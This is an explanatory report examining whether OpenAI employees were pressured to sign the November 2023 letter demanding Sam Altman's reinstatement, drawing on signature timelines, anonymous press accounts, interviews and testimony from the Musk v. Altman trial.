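# Were OpenAI staff pressured to sign the November 2023 letter backing Sam Altman?

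## The letter, the count of signatures and what "pressure" can mean

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Monday night nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, and warning that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back.

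People still disagree about what the signatures show. Some take them at face value, as evidence that staff wanted Altman back and were ready to quit to get him. Goldman (2024), looking back in Fortune six months later, described the OpenAI of that week as "a model of unity". Others consider the signatures poor evidence of what anyone believed, because people signed in the middle of the night, at the urging of colleagues, while nearly everyone they worked with was signing too, and with a good deal of their own money at stake. These readings can both be partly right, since an employee could want Altman back and still be pressed by colleagues to say so.

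### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Four directors fired Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research center at Georgetown University. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chairman the same day and quit in protest. By Brockman's account in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), Altman got a text from one of the co-founders on Thursday night and learned around noon on Friday that he was being fired.

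The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Two days later, on Sunday, Altman came back to the office to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, and within hours its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Some OpenAI employees stayed up all night arguing about what to do, and dozens posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

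The letter came out of that night. The directors did not give way at once. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, which carried the Financial Times' reporting. They never had to find out. At 10 pm on Tuesday in San Francisco, as Tech Brew (2023) recorded in its timeline, OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who stayed on. (It was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so some accounts date the return to 21 November and others to the 22nd.)

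### What the signers put their names to

Wired published the letter's full text in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The signers began by expressing pride in their work. They then complained about procedure, writing that the "process" by which the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had jeopardized that work and shown that the directors were not competent to oversee the company.

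The signers wrote that OpenAI's remaining executives, its "leadership team", had repeatedly asked for specific facts behind the allegations but received no written evidence, and had come to think that the board was negotiating in bad faith. By their account, the executives had suggested that the directors resign in favor of a qualified board, but the directors had instead replaced Murati. The signers also accused the board of telling the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Directors of a nonprofit could mean that literally, since they answer to the mission and the business is only a means to it, but to an employee reading the letter at two in the morning, it meant that the people in charge were willing to let the company collapse.

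The signers then demanded that all current directors resign, and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as" Taylor and Will Hurd, a politician who had once served on the board. The eventual deal fell short of these demands, as D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not get one.

The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently", unless the board met their terms. The second sentence is firmer, but "this step" still refers to something they said only that they may choose to do. News reports tended to drop the "may". Michigan Public (2023), carrying NPR's coverage, overstated the threat by reporting that all of the signers would quit if the board refused. Nobody had to resign in order to sign, and if the threat worked, nobody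 would have to leave. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer was ready to leave.

The signers also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. On Monday they had only that statement to rely on. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that evening that Microsoft had not commented on any plan to hire the whole staff. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, did not publicly offer them jobs at matched pay until Tuesday morning, when almost everyone who was going to sign had done so. Researchers, at least, had another offer on Monday, when Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said he would match the pay of any who resigned.

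### How many signed, and when

Reporters published different totals that Monday as the number of signatures rose, and most were correct when written. The early totals came from a copy of the letter posted by the journalist Kara Swisher. VentureBeat updated its story with newer counts, as did The Verge in *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to resign and join Microsoft*, using a post by Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI. The rates below are based on a staff of 770.

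| Monday 20 November, San Francisco time | Signatures | Share of 770 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 am | 505 | 66% | VentureBeat |
| Shortly after 8 am | 650 | 84% | *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to resign and join Microsoft* |
| By 1:27 pm | 700 | 91% | VentureBeat |
| By 2:10 pm | 738 | 96% | *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

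VentureBeat gave no time zone. If its times are Eastern rather than Pacific, they move three hours earlier, but the rows stay in the same order. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave "at least 725" on Tuesday, which is lower than Monday afternoon's 738 and so is probably an older count. Some later accounts give "more than 750", which a few late signatures would explain.

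Reports also differed on the size of the staff. Swisher posted that "505 of 700 employees", or 72%, had signed, and outlets such as Tech Monitor repeated those figures. Weng, who worked at OpenAI, put the total at 770. Later counts reached 738 signatures, so the figure of 700 was too low.

The table shows that about two-thirds of the eventual signers signed overnight, though the story is sometimes told as if more than 700 people did. Some 240 more signed on Monday, mostly in daylight and after the news was out. Kerr (2023), in *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave over CEO Sam Altman's firing*, likewise told NPR's listeners on Monday that 500 had signed the night before and that the number had reached about 700 during the day.

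The published letter mentions both Murati's replacement and the "newly announced" Microsoft unit, so that wording cannot be older than late Sunday night, although The Verge supposed that the letter predated that night's events. Either 505 people signed it within a few hours, or some of them had signed an earlier draft that somebody then revised.

The timing of the signatures matters to the question of pressure because not signing became rarer through the day. About 265 people had not signed at dawn, 120 a little after eight, 32 by mid-afternoon and 23 by night. If fear of standing out led people to sign, it should have affected the late signers most. But many who signed at nine in the morning presumably hadn't signed earlier because they were asleep.

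None of these totals comes from an audited list. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) reports that the Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee, though a company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter. The figure of 747 comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge. A few mistaken names would hardly change the rate. But support was not literally "unanimous", because 23 people had not signed as of Monday night. We cannot tell from the number alone whether those 23 objected, were on leave, or never opened the document.

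### Three senses of pressure

"Were they pressured?" is hard to answer partly because people use the word for quite different things.

Coercion here means a threat of harm, stated or clearly implied, by someone with power over the person asked to sign. Strong evidence of it would be a message or sworn testimony showing that a manager, an executive or Altman himself tied a signature to somebody's job, pay or standing, or a case of someone suffering afterwards for not having signed. Sun Journal reported that the early signers included Murati, whose name was at the top of the list, as well as the chief operating officer, the chief strategy officer and Weng. Everyone could therefore see what their bosses wanted, which gave junior employees a reason to feel uneasy but was not a threat.

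Social pressure can arise without any threat, from colleagues' requests, visible expectations and the fear of standing out. The evidence for it would be calls and messages urging people to sign, and signers' own accounts of why they did. The setting made this kind of pressure easy. Brockman later recalled employees packing into backyards around the Bay Area to give speeches, and so many people signing that Google Docs crashed for a while, according to a summary of Business Insider's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. He described this as overwhelming support, and it may well have been, but a shared document normally also lets everyone who opens it see who has and hasn't signed.

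A 2 am call from a manager asking a subordinate to sign is hard to classify, because the subordinate may hear a threat that the manager didn't make. Under this report's definitions, the call is social pressure unless its wording or circumstances clearly implied a penalty. Readers who consider any such request from a boss coercive will find more coercion in the same facts.

A financial incentive to sign comes from what the signer stood to gain or lose, and it can influence people even if nobody called to ask them to sign. OpenAI's employees held equity, and a planned sale of some of it was in doubt that week. Useful evidence includes the sums and dates involved, and whether people with more at stake signed more readily.

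Showing that any of these was present does not show that it changed the result. An engineer who was furious at the board might have got six calls before breakfast from colleagues pressing for a signature, but would have signed anyway. Another engineer, who had doubts about Altman and whom nobody pressed, might have signed out of worry about their equity, and might not have signed without that money at stake. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what people thought before they saw the letter, or what they said later when they had nothing to gain or lose.

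### What a signature might endorse

Even a freely given signature is hard to interpret, because the letter bundled several demands and staff could only sign on to all of them or none. A signer might have wanted Altman as leader, wanted the directors gone regardless of who ran the company next, or mainly wanted OpenAI to survive.

Staff statements from that Monday differed in emphasis. Jan Leike, a senior researcher, criticized the directors, posting that "the OpenAI board should resign." Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at the company was united and gave its survival as a reason: unless Altman and Brockman came back, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern." Sutskever, who had voted for the firing and then signed, wrote about reuniting the company.

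The letter mostly criticizes the board. It doesn't praise Altman's leadership or character, and it answers the charge that he had not been candid only by saying that the directors never produced written evidence. By the time anyone could sign the published text, Altman and Brockman had jobs at Microsoft, three senior researchers who had resigned on Friday were joining them, and the executives still at OpenAI were in open conflict with the directors. An employee who thought on Friday that the board might have had good reason to fire Altman could conclude by Monday that reinstating him was the only way to keep the company together.

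That argument has limits, because the signers asked for Altman by name when they could have asked for a new board and let it choose the chief executive. By later on Monday, Shear had also promised to hire an independent investigator and have a report on the firing within 30 days. An employee who signed after that and whose chief complaint was the missing evidence might have waited for the report. Few did, though a month must have seemed long to people who expected the company to be gone by then.

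## What current and former staff told reporters and the public

Within three weeks of Altman's return, Business Insider published a report citing unnamed current and former OpenAI employees. It mostly covered why staff had not wanted to work at Microsoft, but some of their comments concerned the letter. In *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a summary for the technology site Wccftech, Sohail wrote that some employees had felt pressured to sign.

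Sohail did not say how many people described pressure, who had applied it, or whether they feared a colleague's disapproval or a boss's. It is also unclear whether they had felt the pressure themselves or had seen others feel it.

A former employee told Business Insider that the threat to leave "was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). This person was still in touch with people at the company, but unless they had quit in the two or three weeks since the letter, nobody would have asked them to sign it, and they were describing other people's motives. A current employee, whose account was closer to first-hand, called Microsoft "the biggest and slowest" of the large technology companies. Sohail added that Microsoft's offer of jobs was only verbal at that point. But according to DailyAI, insiders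 also said that staff really were prepared to leave, though for other AI startups. Both accounts could be true if staff meant the threat to quit but not the threat to join Microsoft.

If the threat was a bluff, employees risked little by making it, which counts somewhat against the idea that they had to be pushed. According to Sohail, the bluff was meant to get Altman back, which suggests that at least some of the bluffers wanted him back. One employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive; this person's reason was the large amount of money at stake.

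Other details often included in retellings are that long-serving employees drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to ask for signatures. Both seem to come from an unnamed employee in the same Business Insider report, and neither DailyAI nor Sohail repeated them. No named witness to the calls has come forward, and it is unclear whether the unnamed employee got a call or only heard about them.

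It's plausible that staff got calls of some kind, since somebody must have told the people who signed overnight about the letter. Whether those calls amounted to pressure depends on what the callers said, which we don't know. They may have just mentioned the letter and suggested having a look, or they may have said something like "you're the only one on the team who hasn't signed".

### A refusal on the record

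Leopold Aschenbrenner spoke on the record about pressure to sign. He was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he had not signed the letter, "despite pressure to do so."

Those five words are first-hand and on the record, which makes them better evidence than anything in the summaries of Business Insider's report. They are also all Aschenbrenner said about the pressure, because Patel next asked how many others had refused. He never explained who had pressed him or how, so he might have meant a string of messages from friends or a talk with his manager. We can still conclude from his answer that at least one person felt pushed to sign and was able to refuse.

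Patel suggested that about eight people had held out. Aschenbrenner replied only that it was "not that many", and named Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike as the two most senior. Patel was plainly guessing, and his figure is well below the 23 who had not signed by Monday night. A few late signatures would explain part of the difference.

Aschenbrenner refused to sign even though, he said, he thought by Monday morning that the directors should probably resign because they had lost too much credibility with employees. Leike posted much the same opinion on X that day. Two of the best-known people who didn't sign therefore agreed with the letter's main demand, so refusing to sign didn't necessarily mean supporting the board. Some signers may also have shared Aschenbrenner's doubts about the terms and signed anyway.

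Aschenbrenner's stated objection was that the letter "didn't call for an independent board". That doesn't quite match the published text, in which the signers asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. He may have meant something narrower, since the signers didn't ask for an entirely independent board or say who should fill the remaining seats. They also proposed the names themselves, and investors who wanted Altman back had reportedly listed Taylor as a possible director that weekend. Someone worried about whether the next board could stand up to Altman could reasonably have found this inadequate. Or Aschenbrenner may have been remembering an earlier draft, if there was one.

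### Did refusing cost him his job?

If OpenAI had punished people for not signing, that would be strong evidence that staff who were afraid not to sign had good reason to be. Aschenbrenner's dismissal is the obvious case to check.

In the spring of 2024, Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in The Information that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Their article, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, cited one person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner said the company gave its employees the same reason.

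He disputes that what he shared amounted to a leak. He told Patel that he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, and had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this a secret, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

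In 2023 Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. After a security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* focused on this dispute. In the interview itself, he said that the alleged leak was the main charge, and that the earlier warning was why the company fired him instead of warning him again.

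He said that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him about his views on AI and security, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been "up to" during the board events. He also listed not signing the letter among the ways he had annoyed people at OpenAI.

That is suggestive but weak evidence. Aschenbrenner did not claim that OpenAI fired him for refusing to sign, or that the lawyer asked about the letter. He had bypassed his managers and gone to the board earlier that year, so a lawyer looking into leaks would have wanted to know whether he was in contact with the directors that week even if he had signed. He also said that he had been promoted a few months before his dismissal, but he gave no date. If the promotion came after November, refusing to sign did him no immediate harm.

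The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, saw a wider pattern in how many of those who refused to sign had left within about six months. Karpathy and Leike had left by then. But Leike resigned, and people who disagree with a company's direction tend to leave whether or not anyone punishes them. Sutskever, who signed the letter, also left, in the same week as Leike. We can't tell from a few departures among people already at odds with the leadership whether there was a penalty for not signing.

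Nobody who signed the letter in November 2023 could have known that Aschenbrenner would be dismissed the following spring. At most, his dismissal could show that any fears the signers had were reasonable.

### Helen Toner on fear of retaliation

Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, said employees had seen him retaliate against people for criticizing him and were "really afraid of what might happen to them", as quoted in *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*. She was speaking on The TED AI Show, a podcast, in an interview released on 28 May 2024, her first long one since OpenAI's investigation of the affair had closed. She also accused Altman of "outright lying to the board" in some cases, Fortune (2024) reported.

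Toner voted to remove Altman and lost her board seat when he came back, so she has an obvious interest in explaining the letter without concluding that nearly all the staff thought she was wrong. The directors had been hearing complaints about Altman from senior people for some time, so she could know that some employees were afraid of him. She was much less able to know why hundreds of engineers she had never met signed a letter demanding her resignation.

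Her claim also concerns a more serious kind of pressure than nagging by colleagues. If people knew that Altman punished critics, they would understand the risk of refusing to sign without being threatened, and that would come close to coercion. Employees had to think about who their boss would be the following month, even though Altman had just accepted a job at Microsoft and had no power over anyone at OpenAI that Monday. If the letter worked, he would be running OpenAI again, and if it failed and people followed him to Microsoft, he would be running the new team there. Someone who had refused to sign would be out of his reach only if the board won and the company survived, and by Monday that must have looked like the least likely outcome.

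So the fear would have made sense, but Toner's account includes no example of someone who signed because of it, or of retaliation connected with the letter.

### What the later investigations add

Two books about OpenAI and a long magazine investigation have since covered the same days. They give more detail on how staff and executives viewed the board than on who asked whom to sign.

For *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, Mira Murati was the first to sign the letter. She had been one of the board's main sources of complaints about Altman. She had told Toner that he made different promises to different people, and she and Sutskever had collected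 documents and screenshots that the directors received.

This is the clearest case of a signature that did not match the signer's view of Altman, but it doesn't show that anyone pressured Murati to sign. She may have concluded, after the board replaced her, that the company would not survive without him. Most of the junior employees who saw her name on the letter would not have known that she had helped make the case against Altman, and would have taken her signature as an endorsement from the executive who knew his work best.

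The same article gives a reason staff could have been angry at the directors without being pressured. About two hours after the firing, OpenAI held an all-staff meeting, where Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever answered that he could not go into details. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, tells a similar story in her book *The Optimist* (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, says the board "failed to persuade executives and employees" that Altman should go. After getting no explanation at Friday's meeting, employees had the weekend to grow angrier.

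In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos that OpenAI insiders had compiled about Altman's alleged deceptions, and reported that people close to him had privately doubted whether he could be trusted, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They also described an organized effort to bring him back, which Altman ran from his house in San Francisco with help from the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. This campaign makes it harder to see the whole week as a spontaneous staff uprising, though it does not show that the campaigners collected the signatures.

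### Employees who said otherwise

Some employees said publicly that they were not afraid. Chelsea Voss was the most direct. She was an engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2019 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On 21 November, a few hours before OpenAI announced Altman's return, Voss (2023) posted a thread disagreeing with Geoffrey Irving, the former colleague who had hired her. She wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again" and that she felt "safe expressing myself to leadership."

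Voss gave her name and spoke from four years' experience, which is more than Business Insider's sources could offer, but she described only herself and didn't mention the letter. She posted her praise of Altman while his return was being negotiated, when such a post would have been sensible for either a sincere supporter or someone who was nervous. There is no reason to doubt that Voss was sincere, but a public statement made that week is open to the same suspicion as a signature, so it can't do much to dispel it.

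Another employee, who posts on X as roon, wrote the same day about "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions", in a post that Reason quoted with approval. Like the staff meeting, the post suggests that many employees were furious with the directors, but it doesn't show whether anyone pressured those who weren't.

The speed of the signing is a better argument against pressure. It is some evidence against pressure from a few executives working through a staff list, who would probably have struggled to browbeat 500 people in one night. It is weaker evidence against a larger effort, since twenty volunteers who each reached ten people an hour would get through 500 in two and a half hours.

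More importantly, social pressure doesn't require anyone to make calls. Imagine 100 employees watching a shared list of names. One will sign no matter what, a second will sign once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the last, who will sign only after the other 99. All 100 will sign, possibly within minutes, although only one would have signed alone. If all 100 were instead angry enough to sign without seeing any other names, the list would be just as long and would fill up just as fast.

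The first group is a cascade, in which each signature makes the next one easier to give and harder to withhold. The actual staff were surely a mixture of the two groups. Telling them apart would require knowing who signed in the first minutes, and whether people who opened the document early and closed it again came back once it had filled up. The published counts begin at 505 signatures, which is too late to show this. Employees who spent that night arguing about what to do were not just following the crowd, but arguing at three in the morning with colleagues who have already signed also involves some pressure.

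### Why leavers said so little

Until the middle of 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong reason not to speak up, even if they had signed under pressure. A lack of such accounts from before then is therefore only weak evidence that few people were pressured.

Employees' contracts required them to sign a "general release" when they resigned, which sounds like an ordinary agreement not to sue. The document they received also contained a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company, and a clause requiring them to keep the agreement itself confidential. Anyone who didn't sign within sixty days could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the tender offers in which they could sell that equity, so even those who kept it had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

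Aschenbrenner was free to talk to Patel because he had refused to sign. His case was slightly unusual because he left just before his equity would have vested. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth nearly a million dollars, on condition that he sign.

The arrangement became public in May 2024. Altman then wrote, in a statement reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He added that former employees who had signed the old agreements could contact him to have them fixed. The next month, a group of current and former employees of AI companies complained publicly about such agreements, among other things. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that in the news article announcing their campaign, one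 of the organizers, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, complained about only one specific incident at the company, which involved Microsoft's testing of a model.

These agreements skewed what the public heard. A former employee could freely praise the letter as a moment of solidarity, but would clearly have breached the agreement by saying that managers had bullied people into signing it. The agreements also help explain why a former employee would talk to Business Insider only anonymously. But they bound people who had left, and nearly all the signers were still at the company in December 2023. If those people had anything to tell, they kept quiet out of ordinary reluctance to criticize an employer that had just won a very public fight.

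The agreements are a weaker explanation for silence after mid-2024, when former staff could speak more safely. Some may still have worried about future tender offers or not wanted to embarrass friends. But if managers had explicitly threatened many employees, at least a few would probably have described the threats under their own names since then. The complaints that former staff did make were mostly about safety, security and the agreements themselves.

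The anonymous reports are the main remaining evidence of how common pressure was, but they can't establish it. If ten signers had told Business Insider they felt pressured, they would be a little over 1% of the 747 who signed, and the reporter could have found them whether the true number was ten or five hundred. It is also unclear whether such a sample would overstate or understate the pressure. Employees with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, but employees who are afraid of their boss are less likely to, even with a promise of anonymity.

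## What witnesses and messages showed in Musk v. Altman

Three people who signed the letter have since testified about that weekend, under oath and under their own names, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the judge then dismissed the suit. The jurors did not have to decide what the letter meant. It came up because Musk's lawyers spent a good deal of time on the week of Altman's firing, trying to show that he could not be trusted.

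### The reasons signers gave under oath

Rosie Campbell was the closest of the three to an ordinary employee. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, later on a team that studied how to prepare for AI more capable than people. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury that she signed the letter only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety than OpenAI did. She understood that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

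The signers had warned that they might leave for Microsoft, but Campbell signed to keep people from leaving. For her, at least, the threat was one she hoped never to carry out, which is close to what the anonymous former employee meant by a bluff. She was also concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. She had still signed a demand that the old directors resign, because it was the only letter on offer.

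Sutskever signed the letter even though he had voted to fire Altman and had written the board a 52-page memo against him. He told the court he changed sides because he felt "the company would be destroyed" otherwise, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said he signed the letter to try to save the company. He also called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", according to the Observer.

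Sutskever did not say that his opinion of Altman had improved. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he confirmed that he had believed his memo's charge of "a consistent pattern of lying" when he wrote it. He criticized how the board had handled the firing, calling it "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced. At trial he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the deposition, Musk's lawyer asked whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his equity. He answered, "I was not concerned," and his own lawyer then told him not to say what the equity had been worth.

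Sutskever also said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to cheer when Altman went, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". His guess deserves some attention because he had worked at the company since its early days. He may have misread people, or many of them may have been fairly indifferent to Altman until Friday and become angry when the directors wouldn't explain themselves. In the second case, the signatures would reflect the board's behavior that weekend more than how staff had felt about Altman before it.

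He also confirmed the letter's claim that the board had told executives it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. By his account, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner gave roughly that reply, though he thought "she said it even more directly than that". Signers who took the line as proof that the board would let OpenAI collapse were therefore relying on something a director had actually said. But the prediction of collapse came from the executives, who wanted Altman back.

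Jurors watched Mira Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also objected that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported live in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She said that after his return, Altman continued to put off decisions and tell people what they wanted to hear.

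Coverage of their testimony doesn't report any of the three saying that anyone pressured them to sign. This is weak evidence in the case of Murati and Sutskever, who were so senior at OpenAI that hardly anyone could have pressured them. It is stronger evidence in the case of Campbell, who had managers in 2023. She had left the company by the time of the trial and was testifying for the side that wanted to damage Altman, so she had good reason to mention a threat if there had been one. But the lawyers questioned her mainly about what had become of OpenAI's safety teams, so she may not have had an opening to mention it.

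All three gave much the same reason, which gets stronger as more people act on it. OpenAI could have survived losing fifty employees but probably not seven hundred. Each new name therefore made collapse more likely if the board held out, and gave anyone who mainly wanted the company to survive a better reason to sign. Signatures would rise quickly this way even if nobody feared a colleague or a boss, but they would also rise quickly if people were afraid of standing out, so we can't tell from the speed of the signing which happened.

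### The messages of 19 and 20 November

Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning, which became trial exhibits. Field quotes many of them in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Altman was still bargaining on Sunday evening. He told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on an arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that it was time to prepare for "plan b".

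Murati then met the directors, and Altman texted to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had explained why he could not be chief executive, and they wanted a new one in place that night: Shear, whom she described as "rando twitch guy". Altman wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

In the same exchange, he asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and that they just didn't want his "hand on agi".

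Field doesn't say when Altman asked about the letter. But Altman also asked whether D'Angelo knew that Murati had rehired him, which sounds like a question from when she was still interim chief executive and could try to rehire people. Field puts the "very bad" text at around 2:30 on Monday morning, which can't be San Francisco time, because the board had already named Shear by the end of Sunday there and Murati was writing about a decision still to come. The timestamps may be in another time zone.

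If he also asked about the letter in those hours, an earlier draft existed before the board replaced her, and some of the 505 people who had signed by dawn may have signed a different version from the one Wired printed.

Early on Monday Murati texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time, and she said it seemed so because Sutskever had "signed our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the OpenAI team, saying it was very important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk). Field confirms that Murati was the first to sign the letter.

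So Altman knew about the letter before the board received it, and he raised its timing with Murati. The most senior executive still at OpenAI signed first, called it "our petition" and kept Microsoft informed of its progress.

Murati's testimony does not conflict with this. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*, a short digest of the day's coverage, she said that staff, not Microsoft, had organized the petition. Her answer cleared Microsoft, a defendant, of organizing it but left open which staff did, and Murati was on the staff herself.

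None of these messages mentions an employee who was reluctant to sign or a penalty for not signing. They also don't show that Altman wrote the letter or asked anyone to collect signatures. Murati's reply is slight evidence that she wasn't driving the signing at that point, since someone who believes the directors won't care if everyone quits has little reason to pressure reluctant engineers to sign. But she sounded much more hopeful by Monday morning, and most of the later signatures came after that.

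McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees that weekend to say, "There's been an evil coup," Piedmont Exedra reported. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign", according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the case.

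McCauley's account suggests that the two men were building support, and Scott's that people volunteered it, though they may have been describing some of the same conversations. Both accounts are secondhand, since McCauley was repeating reports and Scott had presumably heard about the "horde" from Altman, Brockman or someone close to them. But if Scott was right, many people had offered to resign before there was a public list showing who had signed. His account is better evidence of willing support than the signatures are, though "horde" could mean dozens of people or hundreds, and employees who write to a boss who has just lost his job are likely to be the ones who liked him.

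### Why a boss's name matters

An executive who signs first has not threatened anyone, but her signature changes the decision for the people who work for her. They can expect her to learn who signed and to keep deciding what they work on and how fast they are promoted. She may never hold a missing name against anyone, but an employee deciding at two in the morning can't be sure of that, and signing takes only a few seconds.

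Employees also took cues from who had signed, and most of those who read Murati's signature as an endorsement of Altman would not have known that she had contributed to the case against him. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how far her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision to fire Altman, according to Field. Toner had lost her board seat partly because Murati sided with Altman, and her account is bitter in places. But Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Employees who followed Murati's lead were relying on someone whose reasons were more mixed than her signature suggested. Her signature may have influenced more people than any phone call did, and few of them would have felt it as pressure.

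The executives' signatures also had a more benign effect. Employees who tell their board to resign normally risk being fired, so some people who were furious with the directors would have hesitated to do it alone. Seeing the chief technology officer and the chief operating officer on the list made it safe for them to say what they thought. The same names could have made other employees feel they had no choice, and the signatures alone can't show who felt pressured.

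Determining which effect was larger would require a record of when each person on each team signed. If people signed soon after their own manager did, regardless of what they had thought of Altman before, the managers' signatures probably mattered a lot. The trial exhibits that reporters have described include no such record.

### How far to trust the witnesses

An oath makes witnesses more careful about facts that others can check than about why they signed a letter, which only they know and may no longer remember well. Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the letter, and he and Campbell testified at trial two and a half years after it. By then OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it would flatter a witness to remember signing in order to save it. But Sutskever did not invent this reason later, since he wrote about reuniting the company on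 the day he signed.

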